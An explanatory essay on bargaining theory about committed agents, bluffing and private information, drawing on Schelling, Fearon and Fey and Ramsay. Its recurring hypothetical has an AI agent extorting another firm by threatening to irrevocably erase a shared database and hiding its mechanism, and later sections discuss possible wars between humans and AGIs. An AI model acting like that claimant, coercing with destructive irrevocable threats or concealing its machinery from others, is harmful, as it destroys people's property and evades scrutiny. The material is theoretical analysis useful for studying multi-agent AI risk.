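# Private information about resolve as a cause of conflict between committed agents

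## What is a committed agent, and what about it can be private?

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices, usually one that obliges it to carry out a threat or refuse a demand. Commitments can win concessions, because an opponent who knows the agent cannot back down has to concede to avoid a conflict. They can also cause conflicts that neither side wanted, when the opponent does not know about the commitment or does not believe it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with wage disputes and nuclear deterrence in mind. AI researchers have taken it up more recently, as software agents begin to deal with one another on behalf of people and firms.

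Suppose two firms share a database, and each has put an AI agent in charge of its interests. One agent, the claimant, demands $100,000 from the other, the target. It announces that it has started a process that will erase the database at midnight unless the money arrives, and that it cannot stop the process. Erasure would cost the target's firm $400,000 and the claimant's own firm $150,000. The target looks at the second figure, concludes that nobody would give up $150,000 to punish a refusal, and does not pay. The announcement was true, so the process erases the database at midnight and the two firms lose a total of $550,000.

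The claimant in this story is a committed agent, which means it does what its commitment requires even when this leaves it worse off at that moment. Its commitment was also irrevocable, so neither the claimant nor anyone acting for it could undo it. If an administrator at the claimant's firm could have halted the process, the commitment would have been revocable, however sincerely the claimant meant it. A bluffer makes the same announcement but backs down if the target refuses. The target took the claimant for a bluffer and called it, meaning that the target refused the demand because it believed, or gambled, that the claimant would not carry out the threat. Breakdown is the costly conflict that followed.

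Resolve is the willingness to accept losses from conflict rather than concede. The claimant's ordinary resolve may have been weak, since it would lose $150,000 and gain nothing by going through with the erasure. But once it had bound itself, it behaved as if its resolve on this one point were unlimited.

The outcome was a failure, and not just a hard bargain, because both sides would have done better under some settlements. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict. Before the claimant bound itself, this range was wide. The target's firm would have done better to pay any sum under $400,000 than to lose the database, and the claimant's firm would have done better to accept no payment than to end up in conflict. The commitment ruled out every payment below $100,000 but left the rest of the range available. A payment of exactly $100,000 would have left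 the target's firm $300,000 better off than conflict did, and the claimant's firm $250,000 better off.

Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints a passage in which the economist Thomas Schelling says that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes threaten in earnest but change their minds when the moment comes. A government that threatens in earnest would pass a lie detector test on the day of its threat, yet might still back down. For the opponent's purposes, it is like a government that bluffs, because what happens after a refusal depends on whether the threatening government can retreat, and meaning the threat doesn't prevent it from retreating.

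### Schelling's two conditions

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates commitment with a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like to get it for $16,000. Saying that he will pay no more achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even at $16,001, he would now spend $21,001 in total on a house worth $20,000 to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

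This works only if the commitment is irreversible and, in Schelling's phrase, "unambiguously visible to the seller". The bet is easier to reverse than it looks, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If the seller does not understand that the buyer is committed, the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing in return.

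The usual illustration of commitment is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window can no longer swerve. Kay, writing about business rivalry, calls such a driver "a certain winner", which is true only if the other driver is watching. Suppose a driver who swerves loses 1 and a driver who crashes loses 1,000. If the other driver sees the wheel go, she swerves, because she would rather lose 1 than 1,000. If she is looking at her mirror and misses it, she still expects him to swerve at the last moment, as he would have done with a wheel, and she holds her course. He then loses 1,000, when with a wheel he could have swerved and lost only 1, so a commitment she doesn't see is worse for him than no commitment.

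She may also see an object fly out of the window and doubt that it was the steering wheel, or suspect that he keeps a spare. This is closer to what went wrong between the two firms, where the target received and understood the claimant's message but did not believe it. Delay can do the same damage. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, where a commitment becomes irrevocable when its author signs but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives.

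New Statesman mentions feigning drunkenness and throwing out the steering wheel as ways in which it can be rational to appear irrational. The strategist Herman Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality", and his definition, in a Hudson Institute collection of his sayings, covers both irrational conduct and the mere expectation of it. The distinction matters here because feigning drunkenness changes only the other driver's beliefs and leaves the pretender able to swerve, while throwing out the wheel removes that ability whether or not anyone believes it.

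### Strength, dislike of conflict, and the ability to back down

Private information is what one side knows about itself but the other cannot observe. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives two standard examples from the study of war: a state's military capabilities and its payoff from prevailing. That is, an opponent may not know how strong an agent is, or how much the agent minds conflict compared with what it hopes to win. James Fearon's bargaining model, which most later work on the subject builds on, shows how this uncertainty can lead to war. Whether a committed agent can still back down is also private information.

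In practice, an agent's strength can be a poor guide to how much it dislikes conflict. Kahn observed, in the Hudson Institute's collection, that early in the nuclear age British forces could probably have done more damage to the Soviet Union than Soviet forces could have done to the United States. Yet he was reasonably sure that the British did not worry the Soviets much, while the Soviets worried the Americans a great deal. His explanation was that deterrence depends on how determined the other side thinks a state is, as well as on the state's weapons.

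Both of these facts leave evidence behind. Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false. For example, a reputable doctor can vouch for a person's health, and audited books can prove costs and income. The claimant could have shown its strength by deleting a single record from the database, and how much it minded conflict by opening its accounts. The target knew that the claimant could erase the database and had correctly guessed what erasure would cost the claimant, but it made the wrong prediction anyway. The target had no evidence about whether the claimant could still back down.

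Such evidence is hard to find because a committed agent and a competent bluffer may behave identically until they are tested. In the example, they differ only in what they do if the target refuses.

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Committed agent | Collects $100,000; database survives | Erases the database |
| Bluffer | Collects $100,000; database survives | Backs down; database survives |

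The target can see the right-hand column only by refusing, which costs it $400,000 if the agent turns out to be committed. A history of successful threats does not help much either, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. A claimant that has collected from twenty earlier targets might therefore be of either kind. Schelling notes that the more certain a threatener is to carry out its threat, the less likely it is to have to. This helps deterrence, but it also means that the most effective commitments produce the least evidence that they are real.

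Schelling comes close to the problem in a thought experiment about a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Only members can commit themselves, so they have the advantage in any bargain. But he assumes that everyone knows who belongs. If they didn't, an outsider could say the words as easily as a member, and a listener would have to guess whether the speaker was bound by them.

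An agent's ability to back down should be distinguished from its resolve, because it changes how an opponent should reason. Formal work sometimes treats commitment as a matter of degree, which makes the inability to back down simply the upper limit of resolve. Dutta (2024), building on Schelling's essay, models commitment as a penalty that a bargainer incurs for conceding. In that model, players who make incompatible demands may hold out for a time and then concede and accept the penalty. An irrevocable commitment can be seen as the extreme case, in which the bargainer cannot concede whatever penalty it would accept. This works mathematically, but it obscures how an opponent should use evidence about resolve. Such evidence is mostly about incentives, such as what the agent stands to lose and how prudent it has been in the past. It is informative about an agent that can still back down. With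 a committed agent, even an accurate reading of its incentives misleads the opponent, because the agent would do better to back down but will carry out the threat anyway.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that some threats are inherently persuasive, some have to be made persuasive, and some are bound to look like bluffs. Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches was of the first kind, since nobody supposed he had checked his calculations before making it. A threat to erase one's own database in a quarrel over $100,000 would look like a bluff.

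Experience with human threats may also encourage a target to refuse. Schelling observes that when a threat fails to deter, there is often an interval before anyone carries it out in which both sides want to undo the commitment, though they may not agree on how. A target used to such intervals will expect one and count on a face-saving way out. If the commitment is truly irrevocable, there may still be an interval, but the two sides can't use it to negotiate a way out.

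### Being unable to commit to peace

The phrase "commitment problem" usually means nearly the opposite of this. In Powell's account, two states may fight even though both would prefer an agreement, because without an authority above them to enforce it, neither can bind itself to keep it. He stresses large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects its rival to be much stronger in a few years would accept peace if the rival could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The rival cannot, because once it is strong it will want better terms, so the declining state fights before the shift happens, even though neither state is mistaken about anything.

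Schelling describes a smaller case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the two may find no way to make the promise binding. The prisoner would go free if a device bound him to silence and the kidnapper could see that it worked. The two firms already had a binding device, but the target had no way to see that it was binding. Stronger devices that were just as hard to see would not free the prisoner, and they would make cases like that of the two firms more common.

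Some writing on AI does not distinguish between being committed and being able to convince others of it. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own. The definition suits the post's topic, which is when AI systems could make agreements that others would rely on. But under this definition, the claimant had no commitment ability with respect to its threat, even though it had bound itself completely.

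Powell also warns against explaining too many conflicts by private information. After some years of civil war, the fighters usually have a fair idea of each other's capabilities and resolve, yet they keep fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it. The quarrel between the two firms is a better candidate for this explanation, because a target that knew the truth would have paid. But if the claimant had committed itself to demanding $500,000, the target would have done better to lose the database than to pay, so even perfect knowledge of the commitment would not have led it to pay.

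### Why software agents make the question practical

People and governments find it hard to become committed agents in the strict sense. Schelling calls it remarkable that they have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and describes most of the available methods as ambiguous or unsure. A software agent could be bound by a rule that its developer fixes before any negotiation begins.

Software is also easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Many opponents could therefore face the same disposition to carry out threats at the same time. Copying might also help those opponents, because if the instances are the same, what one does after a refusal is evidence about what the others would do. The paper treats information asymmetries as one source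 of risk and problems of commitment and trust as another, and it lists threats and mistaken commitments under commitment and trust. The breakdown between the two firms required both problems, since the threat bound its maker and the target could not tell that it was binding.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, nevertheless count the ability to commit among the main capabilities that machines will need to cooperate. Their example is a car that lets another into its lane on condition that the other car keeps moving across. They caution that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

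Finally, another party can in principle inspect a software agent, which it can't do with a human negotiator. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions of AI safety often involved agents that check each other's source code. The post doubts that this fits systems produced by large-scale training, since they may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. It considers automatic mechanisms more promising in some cases, if they are separate from the agent's own reasoning and simple enough for an outsider to understand. The claimant's midnight process could have been such a mechanism, with a few lines of code that the target might have read in a minute. The target would have learned from them what was due to happen at midnight, but not whether somebody at the claimant's firm could still switch off the machine.

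## Why would a rational opponent call a genuine commitment?

The target in the database example was wrongly certain that the claimant was bluffing, but a more careful target could also have refused without making a mistake. Paying costs its firm $100,000, while refusing costs $400,000 if the claimant is committed and nothing if it is bluffing. If the target puts the chance of a real commitment at 20 percent, refusing costs $80,000 on average, which is less than paying. Paying makes sense only if that chance is above 25 percent. If one claimant in five is committed and every target knows this, every target will refuse, and one refusal in five will end with an erased database.

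### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why this kind of loss happens when both sides can see it coming. In his example, two states are dividing $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Such splits exist because avoiding war saves the two states a total of $40.

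Suppose A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs A and B cA and cB respectively, measured as shares of the prize. War is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both sides then prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon measures costs relative to what a state hopes to win, so a state that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost, which in his model is the same thing as high resolve.

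Fearon argues that a common explanation for war, that both sides expected to gain from it, doesn't explain why they fought instead of settling. A state that holds only $10 of the $100 would gain from a war worth $30 to it, but it would gain more from a settlement that gave it $40, and its rival would also prefer that settlement to war.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. The states must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling, meaning that neither prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. And they must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the range that both prefer to war. The last assumption looks doubtful for a prize like a throne, and Fearon notes that nobody before the Franco-Prussian War seems to have proposed that the two candidates for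 the Spanish crown take turns. He still thinks that states can usually get around this with money, by linking one issue to another, or by drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

### A better deal against a higher risk

To show how war can happen anyway, Fearon lets one state, A, move first. A seizes some territory, and the other state, B, either accepts the loss or fights to reverse it. If A knows B's cost of war, A takes the most that B will accept, and there is no war. If A does not know B's cost, it faces a trade-off, because a larger grab is worth more if B accepts it but is also more likely to make B fight. Unless A's own costs are too high, its best choice carries some risk of war. In this model, two states can fight even when they agree completely about their relative strength, whereas the historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars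 usually begin when nations disagree about it.

Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 1. Both sides know that A would win a war with probability 0.5 and that the war would cost A 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 to A. B's cost is private, and A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A demands a share of the prize, and B must accept or fight.

If A demands 0.65, a B that accepts keeps 0.35. A B that fights gets 0.5 minus its cost, on average, so it fights if its cost is below 0.15. The chance that A is facing such a B is 0.15 divided by 0.4, or 0.375. A therefore gets 0.65 with probability 0.625 and its war value of 0.4 with probability 0.375:

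0.65 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.556

A demand of 0.5 would have been safe, because even a B with no costs gets only 0.5 from fighting. But it would have given A only 0.5, so A does better by accepting a 37.5 percent risk of war.

A's best demand is 0.65. If A raised it by 0.01, it would collect an extra 0.01 from the 62.5 percent of B's that accept, a gain of 0.00625. The increase would also add 0.025 to the probability of war, and in each extra war A would get 0.4 instead of 0.65, for a loss of 0.00625. Below 0.65 the gain from asking for more is larger than the loss, and above it the loss is larger. If war reduced A's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.1, A would demand only 0.5, and there would be no war.

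### Opponents that cannot back down

Now suppose a share z of B's have irrevocably bound themselves to fight any demand above 0.5. A knows z but cannot tell which B's are bound, and the bound ones have the same spread of costs as the rest. Each bound B is in effect demanding half the prize and threatening to fight for it. A calls the commitment by asking for more than half.

A bound B fights a demand of 0.51 just as surely as it fights a demand of 0.8. Its presence therefore gives A no reason to ask for 0.6 instead of 0.65, and affects only whether A asks for more than half at all. If A does, its best demand is still 0.65, which now yields 0.4 from the bound B's and an average of 0.55625 from the others:

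0.4z + 0.55625(1 − z) = 0.55625 − 0.15625z

This is more than the safe 0.5 as long as z is below 0.05625 / 0.15625 = 0.36. So A will treat every B as if it could back down even when just over a third of B's are committed.

The table compares A's options when no B's are bound and when one in five is.

| A's demand | Risk of war, none bound | A's average payoff, none bound | Risk of war, one in five bound | A's average payoff, one in five bound |
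|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.531 | 0.30 | 0.505 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.40 | 0.520 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.480 |

With one B in five bound, the risk of war is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The commitments add 0.125 to the risk, rather than 0.2, because some of the bound B's have low costs and would have fought anyway. They also don't benefit the B's that make them. A B with a cost of 0.3 keeps 0.35 if it is free to accept A's demand, but ends up with 0.2 if it is bound to fight.

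If A could identify the bound B's, it would ask them for 0.5 and they would accept. It would still ask the others for 0.65, because it would not know their costs, and 37.5 percent of them would fight. The overall risk would be 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. In this example, perfect knowledge of who is committed would prevent two-fifths of the wars.

Suppose instead that A learned every B's cost but not whether it was bound. A would then demand slightly less than 0.5 plus that cost, which an ordinary B would accept. The only wars left would be with committed B's, and the risk of war would fall to about 0.19. It is slightly under 0.2 because A would not gamble against B's with costs below 0.025, from which it could gain almost nothing. But A would be more willing to call committed B's that have high costs. If A knows that war would cost B 0.3, it can demand almost 0.8, and it does better by calling unless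 the chance that B is bound is above 75 percent.

The risk of war also changes abruptly at the threshold. With z just under 0.36, A demands 0.65 from everyone and the risk is close to 0.6. With z just over 0.36, A demands only 0.5 from everyone and there is no war. The unbound B's also benefit from this lower demand, because A can't tell them apart from the bound ones. If z were 0.4 and A could identify the bound B's, it would raise its demand on the rest to 0.65, and the risk of war would rise from zero to 0.225.

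The exact figures depend on the assumptions, especially that A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows what share of B's are bound by a commitment. A real opponent would have to guess that share, and could guess too high or too low.

### Would sufficiently rational agents ever fight?

Some people who write about advanced AI object that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. They argue that war wastes resources, so it can happen only if at least one side is wrong about how the war would go. Two very capable agents would agree on the likely result, perhaps by simulating the war, and divide the prize accordingly.

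In the example, A and B agree about how the war would go, and neither has any false beliefs. Dividing the prize according to the odds would give A 0.5. If one in five Bs is bound by a commitment, A expects 0.525 from demanding 0.65, even after accounting for the wars this demand would sometimes cause, so A would reject that division.

The objection succeeds if A can also learn each B's cost and whether it is bound. A would then ask for 0.5 from the bound B's and for slightly less than 0.5 plus their cost from the others, and nobody would fight. But some B's would be worse off. An ordinary B with a cost of 0.3 keeps 0.35 if A knows neither fact about it, but only about 0.2 if A knows both. That B has a reason to hide or misstate its cost, so A may lack the information even when both sides are rational.

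A defender of the objection could reply that rational agents would not bargain by ultimatum. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, examine whether any other procedure, from haggling to formal arbitration, would help. Their main tool is a theorem, the revelation principle. Any outcome that a procedure produces in equilibrium can also be reached through a simpler procedure in which each side just reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If none of these simpler procedures can guarantee peace, no procedure can. Fey and Ramsay also assume that agreements are voluntary, meaning that either side can reject a settlement and fight if it expects to do better that way.

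They find that a procedure can guarantee peace when the odds of victory are known and only costs are private. An arbitrator offers each side a share equal to its chance of winning, and neither side gains by refusing because war is costly. In the example, the arbitrator would offer each side half. Even the bound B's would accept, because they have bound themselves to fight only if A would get more than half. If they had bound themselves to insist on 0.6, the same offer would start a war.

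However, A does worse under a procedure that guarantees peace. A B that suffers no harm from fighting will fight if it expects less than half from the settlement. If a peaceful procedure gave that B a better settlement than other B's, the others would imitate it. The procedure must therefore leave every B with at least half on average, and A with at most half. A expects more from making its demand and risking a fight, so it has no reason to go to the arbitrator if it is free to choose.

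Fey and Ramsay prove the general result that agents with more resolve can expect to do better than those with less only if there is some chance of war. If the example has no bound B's, a B with no cost of fighting gets 0.5 and any B with a cost above 0.15 gets 0.35. They get different amounts because the B with no cost fights when A demands 0.65. A procedure that removed the fighting would also remove the reward for resolve.

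Their paper also gives the objection some support. They discuss a bargaining model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which the two sides take turns making offers. Such models usually don't allow a side to go to war in a round in which it makes the offer. When Leventoğlu and Tarar drop this restriction, equilibria without war appear. Some of the wars in this literature may therefore result from the bargaining rules that a theorist happened to choose, and the ultimatum in the example is such a rule. The theorems don't settle how often agents could actually issue an ultimatum, which is an empirical question.

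Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies Fearon's explanations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work. The essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. It treats AGIs as agents that maximise expected utility, and argues that such agents end up in costly conflict for one of three reasons, apart from a few cases it considers implausible:

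- They have private information about their willingness or ability to fight, and cannot or will not disclose it.
- They cannot credibly commit to a peaceful settlement, which is the problem Powell describes.
- They fail to coordinate, for example because they have made incompatible commitments.

The worked example is a case of private information, because the only thing A doesn't know is which kind of B it is facing. A knows how each kind behaves and how common each kind is.

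Clifton also considers agents for which conflict is not costly in this sense. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything other than its preferred settlement. It behaves as if it had made a commitment, although it never chose to. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but they would further complicate an opponent's search for evidence of commitment. The agent's refusal to back down would be part of what it wants, so there would be no bet with a third party or midnight process to find.

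Clifton is less confident than the objectors that greater capability would solve these problems. AGIs might be much better than people at revealing private information to one another, for instance by letting an opponent inspect copies of them, but Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fight. First, building a more transparent successor could take time that an agent cannot spare while its rivals are gaining on it. Second, AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine one another. Third, an agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that an opponent could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. The first two reasons apply mainly to an early period in which several AGIs are developing at once, while the third could persist however capable the agents become.

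### When the uncertainty is about strength

So far both sides have known the odds of victory. If they disagree about the odds, the bargaining range can disappear. In Fearon's $100 example, two states that are each sure of winning both value war at $80, and no division of $100 can give each of them that much. Fearon finds something close to this in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew better than the Russians how far its army had improved.

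Fey and Ramsay show that private information about strength makes peace harder to guarantee than private information about costs does. Suppose the strongest possible A expects to beat an average B 70 percent of the time, the strongest possible B expects the same against an average A, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. The strongest type on each side will fight unless it gets at least 0.6 of the prize. Weaker types can pretend to be strong, so a procedure that guarantees peace must give at least 0.6 to every A and every B, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

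In general, the threshold for peace is the sum of the chances of victory that the strongest type on each side expects, minus 1, which here is 0.4. Some procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if the combined costs of war are at least that high, and none can if they are lower. An outsider could also make up the shortfall with a subsidy, which would have to be at least 0.2 in this case.

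This result bears on Goldstein's argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a conflict between humans and AGIs would be especially prone to information failures, by which he means disagreement about who would win. Such disagreement concerns strength, not resolve. He gives several reasons why AI capabilities are hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory. The fighting might be largely digital, and weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, might do nothing to software. There would be no earlier such war to learn from. AI systems are also hard to interpret, may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and make decisions much faster than people.

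Goldstein accepts that all this could leave both sides equally unsure, in which case they might still agree on the odds. So he adds three reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently. Many humans may be overconfident because they will still think of AI systems as docile after the systems have become capable opponents. And each side may bluff, which would be more effective than usual because there is so little reliable information to check it against.

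Of these explanations, only bluffing fits Fearon's account of how fully rational opponents come to fight. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he treats differences in analysis as a limit on rationality. Overconfidence is simply a mistake. That doesn't make either one unlikely, but both fit poorly with Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both parties play their best strategies.

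The theorem about strength applies when each side knows something about its own strength that the other does not. The absence of any earlier war would leave humans and AIs equally ignorant, so it would not create private information. The opacity of AI systems would create it only if the systems understood their own capabilities better than the humans who test them do.

To reduce disagreement about strength, Goldstein recommends better capability benchmarks, more interpretability research, and wargames that include AI systems. Benchmarks and wargames would help less with the kind of uncertainty in the worked example, where A and B agree exactly on the odds but still go to war half the time when one B in five is bound.

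## Why can a committed agent not simply say so?

In the worked example, A goes to war with committed B's because it cannot tell them apart from the others. Having each B tell A whether it is bound would not solve this problem. Fearon adds this step to his model by letting B make any announcement it likes before A chooses a demand. As long as making the announcement does not itself make B worse off, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

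Suppose that A did respond to words, and demanded 0.5 from every B that claimed to be bound and 0.65 from the rest. An unbound B with a cost of 0.3 would keep 0.5 if it claimed to be bound and only 0.35 if it told the truth, so it would claim to be bound, as would every other B. A would therefore learn nothing from the claim. One B in five would still be bound, and A would do best to demand 0.65 from everyone. Half of the encounters would end in war, as they do without communication.

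The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose one announcement leads A to make a small demand and another leads it to make a larger one. Any B that would accept the larger demand does better to make the announcement that brings the smaller one. Only a B that would fight the larger demand might still make the other announcement, and A would not make a demand that is certain to start a war when it could ask for a safe amount instead. The two demands therefore cannot differ. Slantchev (2005) argues more simply in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that if a statement could make an opponent concede, resolved and unresolved leaders would all make it, and the opponent would have no reason to believe it.

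Fearon proves this only for cases in which A does not choose among demands at random. His result allows an announcement to change what A believes, but not what A does. Words can matter more if the two sides expect to meet again in similar disputes, because a B that A catches lying may suffer for it later. They also matter more when the two sides want similar things, a result that *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits to Crawford and Sobel. Two drivers who meet at a junction can believe each other's indicators because both want to avoid a collision. A bluffer and its target also both want to avoid a conflict, but if the target believes the bluff, the bluffer gains and the target loses.

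### July 1914

Fearon's main historical example is the crisis that led to the First World War. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia, and seem to have hoped that Russia would accept the result. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to talk like this whether or not it meant to fight, so they learned little from the warning, and it had little effect.

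The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also worried that others would not believe Germany. On 26 July, as reports arrived that Britain might join France and Russia, he told his assistant that Britain and France might promise to support Russia without really believing that mobilisation meant war for Germany. They might think Germany was bluffing, he said, and bluff in return.

Yet he was also hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria. He expected that openness would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could lose him the Social Democrats' support at home and turn British opinion further against Germany. He therefore avoided asking pointed questions about what Britain would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Fearon suggests that Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria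 and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

Private information explains only part of the crisis. German leaders also feared that Russia would become much stronger, and Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war. But the incentive to misrepresent made it hard for them to learn how large the risk was.

### Why a committed agent might keep quiet

A state may exaggerate its resolve because an opponent that expects a fight may offer better terms. A committed agent's reasons for concealment are less obvious, since a secret commitment wins no concessions. Fearon gives several reasons why states hide their resolve or capabilities. They may fear that disclosure would expose a weakness or spoil a first strike, or they may want to avoid looking like the aggressor.

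All of these could apply to the claimant in the database example. If it showed the target where the midnight process was running, the target's engineers might attack first and shut it down. The code might also reveal a weakness. If the process checks only whether $100,000 has arrived by midnight, the target could pay and then cancel the payment a minute later. Proof that the claimant had built a machine to destroy a shared database would also give a court, or the claimant's own customers, good evidence of who started the quarrel. The claimant might therefore want the target to know that it was committed, but not want to hand over the evidence.

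Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had too, so Japan could have gained by convincing the Russians that its army was better than they supposed. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it merely said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

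Agents also have reason to misrepresent themselves when they expect later disputes. A leader may fight a damaging war because a concession would show other states that the leader is reluctant to fight. Some accounts explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may also fight a larger one, even expecting to lose, to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Likewise, an uncommitted agent with many future opponents might carry out a threat that it could have withdrawn, and observers would wrongly conclude that it had been committed.

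### A bluffing game

Fearon's result applies to statements that an agent can make without penalty. In practice, an agent usually loses something when a target calls its bluff, such as its standing with other opponents. A simple game shows how much difference this loss makes.

One agent in ten is committed and always threatens its target. It demands 40, and will inflict a loss of 100 if the target refuses. The other agents can back down, and each chooses whether to bluff by making the same threat. A bluffer gains 40 if the target pays and loses 20 if the target refuses. An agent that makes no threat neither gains nor loses anything. Everyone knows these figures, but the target cannot tell which agents are committed.

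If nobody bluffed, every threat would be real and every target would pay, so an uncommitted agent could gain 40 by bluffing. If every uncommitted agent bluffed, only one threat in ten would be real. A target would then lose 10 on average by refusing and 40 by paying, so every target would refuse and every bluffer would lose 20. In equilibrium, where no agent or target can gain by changing only its own behaviour, some uncommitted agents bluff and targets sometimes refuse to pay.

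Targets will give in to some threats and refuse others only if they lose the same amount on average either way. A target loses 40 by giving in. By refusing, it loses 100 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff, so the average losses are equal when 40 percent of threats are real. Out of every 100 agents, 10 are committed and all 10 make threats, so there must be 25 threats. The other 15 come from the 90 uncommitted agents, so one in six of them bluffs.

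Uncommitted agents, in turn, will only sometimes bluff if bluffing earns them nothing on average. If targets call a share c of threats, this means that

40(1 − c) − 20c = 0

so c is 2/3, and targets call two threats in three. Breakdown occurs when a target calls a committed agent. The probability is 0.1 × 2/3, or 6.7 percent of encounters.

Now suppose that a bluffer loses nothing when called. If targets paid even a small share of threats, every uncommitted agent would bluff. Only one threat in ten would then be real, and no target would pay. So in the only possible equilibrium, targets call every threat, every committed agent ends up in a conflict, and 10 percent of encounters break down. A threat can still make the target think the agent is more likely to be committed, because some uncommitted agents may stay silent when they expect to gain nothing from bluffing. But it never makes commitment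 seem likely enough for the target to pay, which is consistent with Fearon's result.

The table shows what happens as the loss to a called bluffer increases.

| Loss to a called bluffer | Bluffers per 100 agents | Share of threats that targets call | Breakdowns per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 or more | 100% | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 15 | 50% | 5 |
| 60 | 15 | 40% | 4 |

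If bluffers lose more when they are called, targets can call less often and still keep bluffing from being profitable. The number of bluffers does not fall, because it depends on what the target stands to lose.

Committed agents do badly in this game. Suppose that a committed agent loses 60 when it carries out its threat, and a bluffer loses 20 when called. The committed agent collects 40 a third of the time and loses 60 otherwise, for an average loss of 26.7. An uncommitted agent breaks even on average. Making commitments rarer would not help the agents that still made them. If only one agent in twenty were committed, there would be half as many breakdowns, but targets would still call two-thirds of the real threats. If more than 40 percent of agents were committed, targets would do better to pay whenever they were threatened, and there would be no breakdowns.

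### Costs paid at once and costs paid on backing down

A costly signal is an action that conveys information because a bluffer would find it too expensive or risky to copy. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A state sinks costs when it does something expensive, such as mobilising troops, and bears the cost whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a cost only if it fails to follow through. The usual example is a leader who makes a public threat and whose voters would punish a retreat, which political scientists call an audience cost.

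Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that this distinction combines two questions: when the signaller incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Separating them gives two more kinds of signal. With instalment costs, the signaller incurs costs in the future whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. With reducible costs, the signaller incurs the cost at once but can offset it by carrying out its threat.

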